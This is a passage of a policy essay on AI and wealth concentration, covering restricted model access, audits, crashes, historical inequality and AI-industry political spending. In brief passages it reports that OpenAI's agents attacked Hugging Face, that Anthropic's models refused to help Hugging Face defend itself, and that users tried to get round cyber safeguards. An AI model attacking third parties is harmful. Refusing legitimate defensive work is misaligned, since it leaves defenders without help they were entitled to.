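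The government let around 100 US organisations regain access to Mythos 5 a few days before access was generally restored, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that OpenAI was asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. So for a short time, a customer's access could depend more on official approval than on ability to pay.

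OpenAI also slowed its own work after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some frontier training for two weeks and did not restart one large training run until 28 August. It also delayed Astra's release by several weeks.

If a leader with a four-month lead stops for three weeks while its rivals continue, the lead shrinks to about 3.3 months, and its value in the example above falls from $10 billion to $8.3 billion. If everyone stops for three weeks, the lead stays the same unless the rivals take longer than the leader to meet the conditions for restarting, in which case it grows. The pauses of 2026 mainly affected two leading developers, so they probably narrowed the gap slightly. A general pause could be harder on newcomers, because a start-up with two months of cash can't survive three months without a product to sell.

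### Audits, licences and a national project

The effect on competition depends on the kind of restriction. The entries below are rough judgements rather than measurements.

| Restriction | Fixed cost | Barrier to entry | Public oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Low for users, higher for the developer that vets and monitors them | Low for rival developers, high for users who can't get approval | Weak if the developer chooses users privately |
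| Audits | Moderate, and similar for large and small developers | Moderate, or low if small developers are exempt | Good if auditors are independent and publish their findings |
| Licences | High, including legal work and waiting time | High | Potentially strong if officials must give reasons and courts can review them |
| One national project | Very high, probably at public expense | Nearly complete | Potentially strong, but secrecy can make it very weak |

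A $5 million audit would cost a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue 0.05% of that revenue, but it would cost one with $20 million 25%. Requiring audits only above a revenue threshold removes most of this disadvantage for small developers. California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and Illinois SB 315 also has a revenue threshold. With a $500 million threshold, no developer would have to spend more than 1% of its yearly revenue on the audit. But a start-up with billions from investors could build a dangerous model before it had sold anything, and it would be exempt from the audit.

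A licensing requirement could exclude newcomers even if applying were free. Suppose officials take six months to review each new model. An established developer can sell its previous model while it waits, but a newcomer has no income. By the time the newcomer gets its licence, its model may be out of date, since most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old. Officials could reduce the damage by setting deadlines for reviews and limiting them to models with dangerous abilities.

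Customers would have costs as well. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises that after the June order, companies need to consider whether to check the nationality of people who use their AI systems. A bank can give this job to its legal department, while a firm with ten employees may avoid the restricted model.

A national project would restrict access the most. 80,000 Hours illustrates the danger with an invented scenario in which the US government, afraid of losing to China, puts all American AI development under one council. A company with an early lead gets three of the council's nine seats and also supplies its AI advisers. When the president proposes blocking the company's merger with a competitor, the council's economic models predict disaster and the proposal fails. The scenario isn't evidence that this would happen, but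 it identifies a weakness in such a project, since officials can't oversee a developer properly if they depend on its systems to judge its conduct.

### Whether one developer would be safer

The best argument for having only one developer is that it could take its time. Suppose two developers can each skip a three-month safety test. If only one skips it, that developer takes $7.5 billion in profit from the other. Skipping the test also adds a 5% chance of an accident that would cost the developer responsible $50 billion, which is an expected cost of $2.5 billion.

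| | The other firm tests | The other firm skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| This firm tests | $0 | −$7.5 billion |
| This firm skips the test | +$5 billion | −$2.5 billion |

Each firm does better by skipping the test, whatever the other does. So both skip it, and each expects to lose $2.5 billion, although neither would lose anything if both tested. A single developer would have no competitor to take its customers. If the delay cost it only $1 billion in lost sales, it would run the test.

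But governments can remove the reason to skip the test without merging the firms. They could require both firms to run it, or make developers pay for more of the harm they cause. If an accident cost the responsible firm $200 billion, skipping the test would cost $10 billion on average, more than the $7.5 billion at stake, so both firms would test.

A national developer might also keep racing against other countries, as the council does in the 80,000 Hours scenario. If it made a mistake, few outsiders would know enough to notice, and the country would have no independent developer with a different system to fall back on. Competition also doesn't always prevent caution, since OpenAI delayed Astra while Anthropic was overtaking it in revenue. But that was one decision after a very public failure, so it is weak evidence about how developers behave when nothing has gone wrong.

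### Admitting more users without arming attackers

Giving everyone full access would end the advantage of the chosen few, but it could also help criminals. Mosk cites a British government test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, though nobody was defending the network. Safeguards reduce the danger without removing it. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Developers therefore also need to notice and stop people who keep trying.

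Strict safeguards hurt defenders too. Forlini reports that Anthropic's models refused to help Hugging Face against the July attack, and Hugging Face turned to an open-source Chinese model. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays some researchers' complaints that the Blue tier's limits put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can remove the safeguards from open-weight models.

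Admitting another user reduces total harm if

damage the user prevents > chance of misuse × damage from misuse.

Good vetting can widen access to powerful AI. Suppose misuse would cause $2 billion of damage and an unverified user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing it. The expected damage is $200,000, so a software company that prevents $1 million of damage should get access, but a hobbyist who prevents $1,000 should not. If identity checks and monitoring cut the chance to 1 in 10 million, the expected damage falls to $200, and the hobbyist should get access too.

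The developers already use parts of this approach. According to The Next Web, Daybreak requires identity checks, monitoring and legal declarations, and individual users need a hardware security key. These requirements are not expensive for a small firm. OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part. Anthropic also accepts applications from security teams and life scientists, so a firm no longer has to wait for an invitation.

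Some access conditions are harder to meet for customers with sensitive data. Anthropic normally keeps what users send to Mythos models for 30 days to check for misuse. It is developing a system that would run these checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure, which could give access to hospitals or banks that can't let an outside company keep their records.

People who never use a restricted model can still benefit from it. The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI spent $1.2 million searching for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a free operating system that runs much of the internet, and preparing fixes. Anyone who installs the fixes is safer. But this help depends on what the AI developer chooses to search, and it gives security firms without access nothing to sell.

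Clear rules would make favouritism harder. Besanson proposes that developers offer access on non-discriminatory terms, disclose what each tier can do and set out how restricted models will reach wider release. Anthropic has similarly asked governments for a transparent legal process, based on technical facts, for blocking unsafe models. Rules could also set a deadline, such as six months, after which the developer must either admit every applicant who meets the published conditions or show an independent reviewer why the danger remains. In the earlier example, a six-month deadline would cap the value of exclusive access at $15 billion.

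## Estimating the effects of job losses, crashes and other disruption

The access restrictions of 2026 moved very little wealth. A stock-market crash could erase more than $20 trillion in a few weeks, and a wave of job losses could make millions of households sell what they own. It is hard to know in advance whether such shocks would concentrate wealth or spread it. A crash first hurts the rich, because they own most shares, but a recovery benefits whoever still owns them.

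### Who has to sell and who can buy

Suppose two families each own a $300,000 house with a $240,000 mortgage, and house prices fall by a fifth. One family keeps its income, waits for prices to recover and regains its $60,000 of equity. The other loses its income, sells for $240,000 and has nothing left after repaying the bank. When prices recover, the $60,000 gain on that house goes to whoever had the cash to buy it.

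Small firms can fail for the same reason. Suppose one large firm has 40% of an industry's sales and 60 small ones have 1% each. If a slump bankrupts 20 of the small firms and the large one wins half of their customers, its share rises to 50%. New firms may later win some of those customers back, especially if AI makes it cheap to start a business.

Bankruptcies can also help newcomers. The telecoms company Global Crossing listed about $22 billion of assets when it went bankrupt in 2002, and a majority stake sold for $250 million the next year. Its shareholders lost their money, but cheap cable capacity helped later internet companies. A crash among AI developers could also put cheap data centres on the market, though chips lose value much faster than cables.

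Disruption can also spread wealth out through means other than falling share prices. Wars destroy property, and governments in an emergency may tax large fortunes heavily or confiscate them.

### A crash and a recovery in numbers

Suppose the richest tenth hold 71 of 100 units of wealth, roughly what they held in the United States in 2007. Of these, 45 are in shares and 26 in other assets. Everyone else holds 29 units, with 5 in shares and 24 in other assets. Share prices then fall by 40%. Some of the others need money, so they sell half their shares to the richest tenth and spend the proceeds. Share prices later return to their old level.

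| Stage | Top 10%: shares | Top 10%: other assets | Everyone else: shares | Everyone else: other assets | Top 10%'s part of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | 45 | 26 | 5 | 24 | 71% |
| After the fall | 27 | 26 | 3 | 24 | 66% |
| After the sale | 28.5 | 24.5 | 1.5 | 24 | 68% |
| After the recovery | 47.5 | 24.5 | 2.5 | 24 | 73% |

The top group pays 1.5 units for shares that are soon worth 2.5 again. About half of its two-point gain comes from buying at this low price. The rest comes from the sellers spending part of their savings, which would have raised the top group's share of wealth to 72% even if the sellers had received the normal price.

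If share prices stay low, the top group stays at 68%, down from 71%. It rises above 71% once shares regain about 83% of their former price. If nobody sells, a full recovery returns everyone to where they started.

Rich people may have to sell as well. An investor who owns $20 million of shares, half of them bought with borrowed money, has only $2 million of her own left after a 40% fall. Her lender will probably make her sell before prices fall that far. Another rich investor will usually buy the shares, so the richest tenth still owns about the same fraction of all wealth, but fewer people within that tenth own the shares.

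### The housing crash of 2008

*Income and Wealth Inequality in America, 1949-2016* (Kuhn, Schularick and Steins, 2019) combines old and new surveys of household finances to measure the effect of the 2008 crisis. The top tenth's share of American wealth rose from 71.3% in 2007 to 77.1% in 2016, the largest rise in wealth concentration since the Second World War. The share of the next 40% fell from 26.2% to 21.8%, and that of the bottom half fell from 2.5% to 1.1%.

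The rise was almost three times as large as in the example, but house prices played a much larger part in it. In 2016, house prices were still 10% below their 2007 peak, while share prices were about 30% above their 2007 level after inflation. The top tenth had most of their wealth in shares and businesses, and the middle class had most of theirs in mortgaged homes.

Kuhn and colleagues calculate from the composition of household wealth that a 10% rise in house prices would lower the top tenth's share of wealth from 75% to about 73.7%. On average since the Second World War, house prices have affected that share nearly five times as strongly as stock prices have, and in the opposite direction. The difference is probably smaller now that stocks make up more of household wealth. Still, an AI crash confined to the stock market could lower the top tenth's share, while one that also brought down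 house prices could raise it.

The same study contains indirect evidence of forced sales. Price changes alone would have cost the bottom half about 15% of their 2007 wealth by 2016. They actually lost more than half, because their wealth had doubled between 1971 and 2007 and was below its 1971 level by 2016. Families who gave up their homes near the bottom of the market missed the recovery, which could explain part of the difference. But student debt also grew and households moved between wealth groups, so we can't tell from these figures how much forced sales contributed.

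### The pandemic

American share prices fell by about a third in five weeks in early 2020, and unemployment rose to nearly 15%. Going by the example, this should have concentrated wealth once prices recovered, which took about six months. Yet Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) reports that, by the Federal Reserve's estimates, wealth inequality levelled off for several years in the late 2010s and early 2020s.

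Government support is the most likely reason. Congress sent money to most households, added $600 a week to unemployment benefits for several months and gave firms loans that most never had to repay. Its relief measures cost roughly $5 trillion in total. House prices also rose, which helped the middle class but hurt people who hoped to buy.

So mass unemployment and a crash need not concentrate wealth if people have enough money to avoid selling their assets while prices are low. But AI might be a harder case than the pandemic, when most of the lost jobs came back within two years, so emergency payments could end. If AI permanently replaces jobs, the same payments would only delay those sales unless the payments continued or people found other work.

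### Rescues that protect owners

Suppose a bank has assets of $100 billion and debts of $90 billion, so its shareholders' stake is worth $10 billion. Its loans to AI companies go bad and its assets fall to $85 billion. Without a rescue, the shareholders lose their whole stake and the lenders lose $5 billion.

| Government response | Shareholders have | Lenders lose | Taxpayers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
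| No rescue | $0 | $5 billion | $0 |
| A gift of $15 billion | $10 billion | $0 | $15 billion |
| $15 billion in exchange for all the shares | $0 | $0 | $5 billion |

The gift protects shareholders at the taxpayers' expense. In the third row, the government puts in $15 billion and gets a bank worth $10 billion, so only the lenders benefit from the rescue. The American government's rescue of the insurer AIG in 2008 was close to the third row. The government took a stake of nearly 80%, and the rescue left AIG's shareholders with little, but the banks AIG owed money to were paid in full.

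A quick rescue can still be better for poorer households than none, because many of them would lose their jobs if the banks collapsed. The effect on concentration depends on whether the government gets a stake in return for its money, and on what it does with that stake. If it sells near the bottom of the market, the buyers get the gains when prices recover.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has tested how banks would cope with a downturn caused by an AI slowdown and trouble in bond markets. According to MyJoyOnline's *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*, the banking system as a whole held up, but banks with 22% of global banking assets ended up with weak capital, compared with 18% in the 2025 test. Some banks could therefore realistically need rescuing, but probably not most.

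### Russia's hurried privatisation

Russia in the 1990s is the clearest example of disruption that concentrated ownership. *From Soviets to Oligarchs* (Novokmet, Piketty and Zucman, 2017) describes how households first lost their savings and then, in many cases, their claims on state companies. Prices rose almost 5,000-fold between 1990 and 1996, so 10,000 roubles saved in 1990 bought about as much in 1996 as two roubles had in 1990.

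In 1992 and 1993, the Russian government gave people vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies. Few households knew what the vouchers were worth. Suppose 100 workers each receive 1% of a factory, and each share will later be worth $10,000. If 70 of them sell at once for $500 each, the buyer pays $35,000 for shares that will be worth $700,000. Small groups bought large numbers of vouchers at low prices, and some also made very profitable deals with the state. In the best known of these deals, "loans for shares", the government handed over stakes in major companies as security for loans that it then failed to repay.

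The top 10%'s share of Russian income rose from under 25% in 1990-91 to over 45% in 1996. The top 1% received less than 6% in 1989, about 16% in 1996 and over 26% in 2008, though their share later fell to between 20% and 22%. The bottom half's share fell from about 30% to less than 10% by 1996 and has since risen to about 18%.

The speed of privatization seems to have mattered. China and the Czech Republic sold their state companies much more gradually than Russia did, and inequality rose less in both. Russia's own housing also changed hands more slowly. Tenants could take ownership of their flats for free whenever they liked, and many waited until the late 1990s or later. People who were given the home they lived in had less reason to sell it for quick money than people who held a voucher they didn't understand.

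Other explanations are possible. Novokmet and colleagues think that unequal pay also contributed to Russia's high inequality, and they can't separate the two causes. Foreigners own much of the capital in Eastern Europe, so some of the region's top incomes go to people who live elsewhere. The figures above are for income because estimates of Russian wealth are even weaker, since they rely heavily on the *Forbes* list of billionaires.

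No rich country now has as much state property to sell as Russia had. But if a government took over failing AI companies during a crash and auctioned them within weeks, the sale would favour the few buyers who had cash and understood the technology. The government could instead keep the shares until prices recovered, or give every citizen a stake that nobody could sell for several years.

### Wars and revolutions that reduced inequality

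The historian Walter Scheidel argues that wars, revolutions, state collapse and plagues have reduced inequality far more than peaceful reforms or financial crises have, according to Quartz. VoxEU's *Inequality* reports his evidence that in a dozen countries that took part in the Second World War, the top 1%'s share of income fell by almost a third on average. The fall was about a quarter in the United States, a half in France and two-thirds in Japan, but only 6% in New Zealand. In seven countries affected by the world wars, the top 1%'s share of wealth fell by about a third between 1914 and 1945. A comparable fall today would cut the American top 1%'s share of wealth from 32.5% to about 22%.

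Wartime destruction caused only part of the fall in inequality. France lost two-thirds of its capital stock, but the United States lost almost none. Governments everywhere controlled prices, rents and dividends, and raised taxes. The average top income tax rate across 20 countries reached almost two-thirds in the early 1940s. High taxes and strong trade unions kept inequality low for decades after the war, which a temporary fall in share prices could not have done. The Great Depression also narrowed wealth gaps in the United States, at first by itself and later with the New Deal's help, but it had little such effect elsewhere.

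These cases are a poor guide to AI disruption because they made workers more valuable. *Stanford historian uncovers a grim correlation between violence and inequality* notes that the fourteenth-century plague killed a third of the population, which left landowners short of labour. Governments in the world wars needed millions of soldiers and factory workers and had to keep them willing. AI that replaces people would instead weaken workers' bargaining position when they most needed help. Even in wartime, Argentina and South Africa became more unequal because established elites profited from exporting food and raw materials. The owners of chip factories might be in a similar position in a future war.

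Expropriation can also reduce measured inequality while concentrating power. Novokmet and colleagues estimate that the top 1%'s share of Russian income fell from a little under 20% in 1905 to about 4-5% for most of the Soviet period. The Soviet elite owned little, but it had special shops and holiday resorts and ran the whole economy. If a government seized all AI companies and a handful of officials controlled them, the top wealth share would fall while economic power became more concentrated.

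### How the AI boom is financed

In October 2026, the IMF named an AI-driven market correction as one of three main risks to the financial system. It warned that AI-linked shares and debt now make up a large part of the stock and debt markets (The Irish Times, *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy*, 2026). AI investment has also helped offset the economic damage from war in the Middle East, so a crash would remove that support when the economy needed it.

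The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks* reports that investors could be disappointed if AI's economic gains are smaller than expected or if AI needs less investment than expected. Lower investment needs would help most users but hurt anyone who had borrowed to build data centres.

Debt makes the present boom more dangerous than it was a year ago. Realtid's *IMF* reports that in October 2025 the IMF's then chief economist thought a crash would not necessarily spread, because shareholders rather than lenders had supplied most of the money. Hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud services and data centres, now issue 10% of new investment-grade bonds worldwide, up from less than 1% in 2024. Hedge funds' positions in shares and loans secured on shares have together grown from 10% to about 15% of rich countries' GDP. In July 2026,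 the hedge fund Situational Awareness lost money on AI investments made largely with borrowed funds, and had to sell when its lenders demanded more collateral.

Small savers are borrowing too, often through funds that magnify the price changes of a single share. Suppose a fund doubles each day's change. If the share falls by 25% one day and returns to its old price the next, the fund loses half its value and then gains two-thirds of what is left. Investors who held the fund throughout lose 17%, even though the share has fully recovered.

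AI companies also finance one another. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), by two IMF economists, describes 14 such deals since 2023, with about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt. In return, the companies that received the money promised $1.4 trillion in future revenue, for example by ordering chips or computing services. If a quarter of this revenue never arrived, the $350 billion shortfall would exceed all the equity in the deals. An investor would lose both on its stake and on the sales it had expected, so trouble at one developer could quickly reach its suppliers and lenders.

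None of this shows that a crash is coming. Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are growing very quickly, and the IMF regards the three risks as manageable on their own. But they become dangerous to the whole financial system if borrowing or weak banks amplify them.

### What a crash would do to today's wealth shares

The top 1% own half of all shares and mutual funds. The next 9% held $20.9 trillion, or about 37%, in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the 90th to 99th*. Together, the top 10% owned about 87%.

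If these proportions still hold, the earlier example can be repeated with the wealth figures for mid-2026. The amounts that people sell are assumptions.

| What happens | Top 10%'s share of household wealth |
|---|---|
| Before the crash | 68.9% |
| Shares fall by 40% and nobody sells | 66.0% |
| Everyone else sells half their shares and prices stay low | 67.0% |
| Everyone else sells a tenth of their shares and prices recover | 69.3% |
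| Everyone else sells half their shares and prices recover | 70.8% |

Even the last outcome would be far from a severe rise in concentration. If the top 1% bought all the stock sold in that case, their share of wealth would rise from 32.5% to 33.9%. If the bottom 90% sold all their stock, it would reach 35.3%, still short of the 37.5% that counts as a moderate rise. The bottom 90% own too little stock for their sales to change the top 1%'s share of wealth much.

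The next 9% have much more stock to sell. Many of them earn high salaries in occupations exposed to AI, so they could lose their jobs and much of their savings at the same time in a crash. If they sold a tenth of their shares to the top 1% after a 40% fall, and prices then recovered, the top 1%'s share would rise by about 0.8 percentage points.

### How long households can wait

Most job losses don't lead to forced sales, because people find new work or have savings. Kuhn and colleagues estimate that close to a quarter of American households have some wealth but less than three months' income. They also cite research in which about a third of households between 1989 and 2010 lived from one payment to the next. Two-thirds of these, or about 22% of all households, owned something they couldn't quickly turn into cash, such as a house. These households are the most likely to be forced to sell,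 since those with no assets have nothing to sell.

How long a household can wait is roughly

months before it must sell = savings / (monthly spending − monthly support).

A household with $10,000 in savings, $4,000 in monthly spending and $1,800 in monthly benefits would run out of money in about four and a half months. If the benefits started two months late, it would run out in less than three. To last through a year of retraining, it would need benefits of almost $3,200 a month. Support therefore has to be generous and arrive quickly.

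The pace of job losses matters for the same reason. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), experts considering a scenario of rapid AI progress expected AI to eliminate about 10 million jobs by 2050. Spread evenly, that is roughly 400,000 a year, fewer than American employers lay off in an ordinary month. If the same losses came within two years, there would be five million a year, and unemployment offices could struggle to keep up. The experts strongly favoured targeted help such as retraining, which would not by itself replace workers' lost wages in the meantime. The general public also supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income.

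To roughly estimate how much wealth these sales could move, suppose 10 million people lose their jobs within two years, and 22% of them sell assets normally worth $100,000 for $70,000 and spend the money. The sellers would lose $220 billion, and the buyers would gain $66 billion. This would be a disaster for 2.2 million households, but the loss is only about 0.1% of American household wealth.

Falling house prices could matter more. Based on the relationship that Kuhn and colleagues calculated, a lasting 10% fall would add about 1.2 percentage points to the top tenth's share of wealth. So mass layoffs might increase concentration most by lowering house prices, which would also reduce the wealth of families who had kept their jobs.

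### Why a falling top share can mislead

In the months after a crash, official figures would probably show wealth becoming more evenly spread. The Federal Reserve's quarterly estimates reflect a fall in share prices almost at once, but they can't reliably show who sold shares until results come in from the next survey, which is held every three years. A government that relied on the quarterly estimates might conclude that the crash had reduced inequality and end its support for households just as they began to sell.

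The number of shares each group owns is a better warning sign than their value. In the example with 100 units, the top group's portion of all wealth falls from 71% to 68% after the crash and the sale, while its portion of all shares rises from 90% to 95%. A fall in the top group's portion of wealth is good evidence of a lasting spread of wealth only if it persists after prices recover, or if prices stay low for years and the rich have not bought other people's assets.

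## Testing whether politics spreads the gains or protects the owners

Congress's relief payments saved many American households from having to sell assets cheaply in 2020, while Russia's hurried privatisation let a few buyers acquire whole industries. In both countries, political decisions strongly influenced who owned what afterwards. Such decisions could also determine whether wealth concentrated by AI stays that way, because governments set taxes, enforce property rights and decide which companies may merge.

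### The loop between wealth and law

Rich people can buy influence over elections and officials, use it to shape tax and competition law, and grow richer under those laws. Krugman describes the present concentration of American wealth as both a cause and an effect of policies such as low taxes on capital and weak antitrust enforcement.

Suppose AI adds five percentage points to the top 1%'s share of wealth, and each added point leads, through politics, to a further g points. The total increase is then

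5 + 5g + 5g² + … = 5/(1 − g).

If g is 0.3, the share ends up 7.1 points higher. If g is 1 or more, the share keeps rising until something outside the loop stops it. g could also be negative. If voters respond to each added point by taking back half a point, g is −0.5 and the share ends up only 3.3 points higher.

Nobody has measured g, and its sign has probably changed before. The great fortunes of the late 1920s didn't stop Congress from raising taxes on the rich in the following decades.

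Political spending appeals to the rich because each of them has a lot at stake. If a proposed tax would cost a man $1 billion, a $10 million donation against it pays off if it lowers the tax's chances by more than one percentage point. For a nurse who would get $800 worth of public services from the tax, raising its chances by one point would justify giving at most $8. It would take 1.25 million people like her to match his donation, and each would be tempted to let the others pay. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with large stakes therefore organise more easily than large groups with small ones.

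### Governments that depend on AI revenue

Donations aside, governments also have a reason to look after workers because they need the taxes workers pay. Suppose a government gets $80 of every $100 in revenue from taxes on wages and $20 from taxes on AI firms' profits. A law that lowers wages by 10% and raises AI profits by 20% would cost it $8 and bring in $4. If the firms paid $80 and workers $20, the same law would cost $2 and bring in $16. A government that cared only about revenue would reject the law in the first case and pass it in the second.

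Trammell and Patel discuss a historical version of this argument, in which democracy spread because industry gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organise. If AI takes away that economic power, workers may lose their political power too.

Oil states are the usual comparison. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait get most of their government revenue from oil, do not tax their citizens' salaries, and give them little say in how they are governed. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that countries more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic. A government with oil money can keep taxes low, buy support and pay for a large security force.

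But the link may not be causal. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found in 2011 that relying more on oil did not generally make a country less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Rich democracies would enter an AI economy with institutions more like Norway's than Saudi Arabia's.

AI revenue also differs from oil revenue. An oilfield can't leave the country, so a government can tax it heavily. An AI firm has more bargaining power than an oil company because it can build its next data centre abroad. Rulers of oil states still need people to serve as soldiers and police, but AI might eventually do those jobs.

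Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive the loss of workers' economic power. They point out that people also have power if they can do enough damage, and that AI may spread this ability widely. Relying on this would be dangerous, and they don't assume that democracy will last by default. Their stronger argument is that redistribution should become easier while democracy lasts, because governments will no longer need to let people keep high earnings to reward hard work, and because voters consider inherited capital income less fair than wages.

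### What the industry spent on politics

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Even without bribes, officials who need a company's engineers to explain its model may adopt the company's view of it. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* describes a survey of foreign policy experts by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The experts named regulatory capture among their top concerns. 75% of respondents expected companies and other nonstate actors to gain leverage over governments by 2035, and only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI. The survey is evidence that the worry is common among foreign policy experts, but it is weak evidence of how likely capture is.

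Direct lobbying is growing quickly from a low level. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) totals the companies' filings at $5.79 million and attributes the difference to accounting methods. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic spent $2.11 million, about one dollar for every $8,000 of its revenue that quarter.

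Election spending was much larger.

| Donor or network | Spending on the 2026 elections | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, which wants stricter AI rules and has support from Anthropic's chief executive | Over $63 million | 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won |
| Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules and has support from OpenAI's president | At least $54 million | 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided |
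| Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network | $166 million | Several losses |
| Elon Musk | Over $445 million | Republicans lost nearly every statewide race in Texas, where he spent about half of this |

Most of these figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The Texas results come from Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

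The networks' success rates are a poor measure of their influence. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, shortly before the election, that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. A network that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have an even chance can expect 42 victories out of 48, even if its spending changes no votes.

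### Whether money changes policy

Donors may want access to the winner more than they want to change who wins. In an experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, an advocacy group requested meetings with 191 congressional offices. Senior officials were three to four times more likely to attend when the group described the visitors as donors rather than just as constituents. But Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed the research in 2003 and concluded that donations have little detectable effect on how legislators vote. They thought this could explain why companies spend so little on politics compared with what government decisions are worth to them.

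Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page looked at outcomes instead, in a 2014 study of 1,779 proposed policy changes. The government adopted a change about 18% of the time when a fifth of affluent Americans supported it, and about 45% of the time when four-fifths did. The views of average citizens made almost no difference once the researchers accounted for those of the affluent and of interest groups. However, other researchers found that the rich and the middle class agreed on about 90% of the proposals. Where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time. Gilens and Page also defined the affluent as people at the 90th percentile of income, so their results don't show how much influence billionaires have.

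Political money is probably most effective at preventing change. NDTV Profit notes that a federal law must pass both the House and the Senate and avoid a veto. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators, so 41 can stop one. If AI concentrates wealth further under existing tax law, owners only have to block changes to that law to protect their gains.

This obstacle also hinders industries that want new laws. Truthout's *The Tech Oligarchs Have Captured Washington*, an opinion piece, reports that cryptocurrency donors gave President Trump's main political fund over $88 million and that his administration closed the Justice Department's cryptocurrency enforcement team. Yet the industry's most important bill failed in the Senate, 49 to 50.

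### Votes and laws against the industry

AI companies have lost several important political fights. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI laws, although several large technology companies had lobbied for the ban. New York later passed an AI law, but the governor signed it only after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's milder one. In November 2026, 43 cities voted to restrict data centres, and in an exit poll two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

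Rival elites can also limit one another. In a congressional primary, Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who wrote the New York law, and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Bores lost, but defeating him was expensive. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that the company's president withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future.

However, these rival networks disagree about how to regulate AI, and both rely largely on technology money. A safety rule might cost one developer more than another, but a tax on shares would cost nearly all their donors money. Competition between elites therefore offers less protection when the issue is who owns the gains.

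### Which link each policy acts on

Policies can interrupt the path from AI to concentrated wealth at different links. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares such policies in a model where production needs both physical capital, such as chips and robots, and thinking by people or AI software. If AI can do all the necessary thinking, software becomes abundant while the machines to run it remain scarce. The share of income going to physical capital then approaches 100%, and the shares going to software and human work approach zero.

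The table below summarises what follows for each policy. The entries for wealth taxes and competition law go beyond the model.

| Policy | Link it weakens | Effect on who owns capital | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on capital income that pays for a basic income | High capital share → unequal incomes | None directly | Owners may move capital abroad or save less |
| Annual wealth tax | High returns → growing fortunes | Gradual | Private companies are hard to value |
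| Auctioned permits for chips and robots | High capital share → unequal incomes | None directly | Governments must monitor factories closely |
| Tax on AI use ("token tax") | AI use → developers' income | None directly | Loses importance if software gets cheap |
| Consumption tax | Unequal incomes → unequal spending | None directly | Barely affects fortunes that nobody spends |
| Universal basic capital (an equal stake in companies for everyone) | High capital share → income for a few owners | Direct | Fails if people can sell their stakes |
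| Competition law | Technical lead → lasting profits | Indirect, through lower profits | Court cases can outlast the technology |

In this model, a basic income reduces inequality only through the tax that pays for it. A fixed payment would also matter less as incomes grew. If average income starts at $70,000 and grows by 10% a year, a $12,000 payment falls from 17% of average income to 2.5% in 20 years. The payment should therefore rise with capital income, but Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to lobby against that. They also recommend barring people from selling or accumulating universal basic capital. Russians who sold their privatisation vouchers cheaply illustrate the risk of allowing sales.

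### Competition law

Software loses its share of income only if developers compete. Suppose a robot produces $50,000 of value a year and costs $20,000 a year to own and run. If ten developers offer software for the robot, the software's price will be close to the few hundred dollars it costs to supply. A sole developer could charge almost $30,000. Growiec and colleagues leave market power out of their model, so they may underestimate how long a token tax would remain useful.

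Competition law can limit such profits by blocking mergers, banning exclusive deals or making it easier for customers to switch. But splitting up a company doesn't spread wealth by itself. If a court divides a $1 trillion developer into two firms worth $500 billion each, the same shareholders own both. They become poorer only when the two firms undercut each other.

Infobae reports that OpenAI has lobbied for antitrust protection when competitors share information. An exemption could let developers warn each other about attacks more freely, but a broad one might also help them coordinate prices. A narrower exemption could cover information about security incidents and exclude anything about prices or customers.

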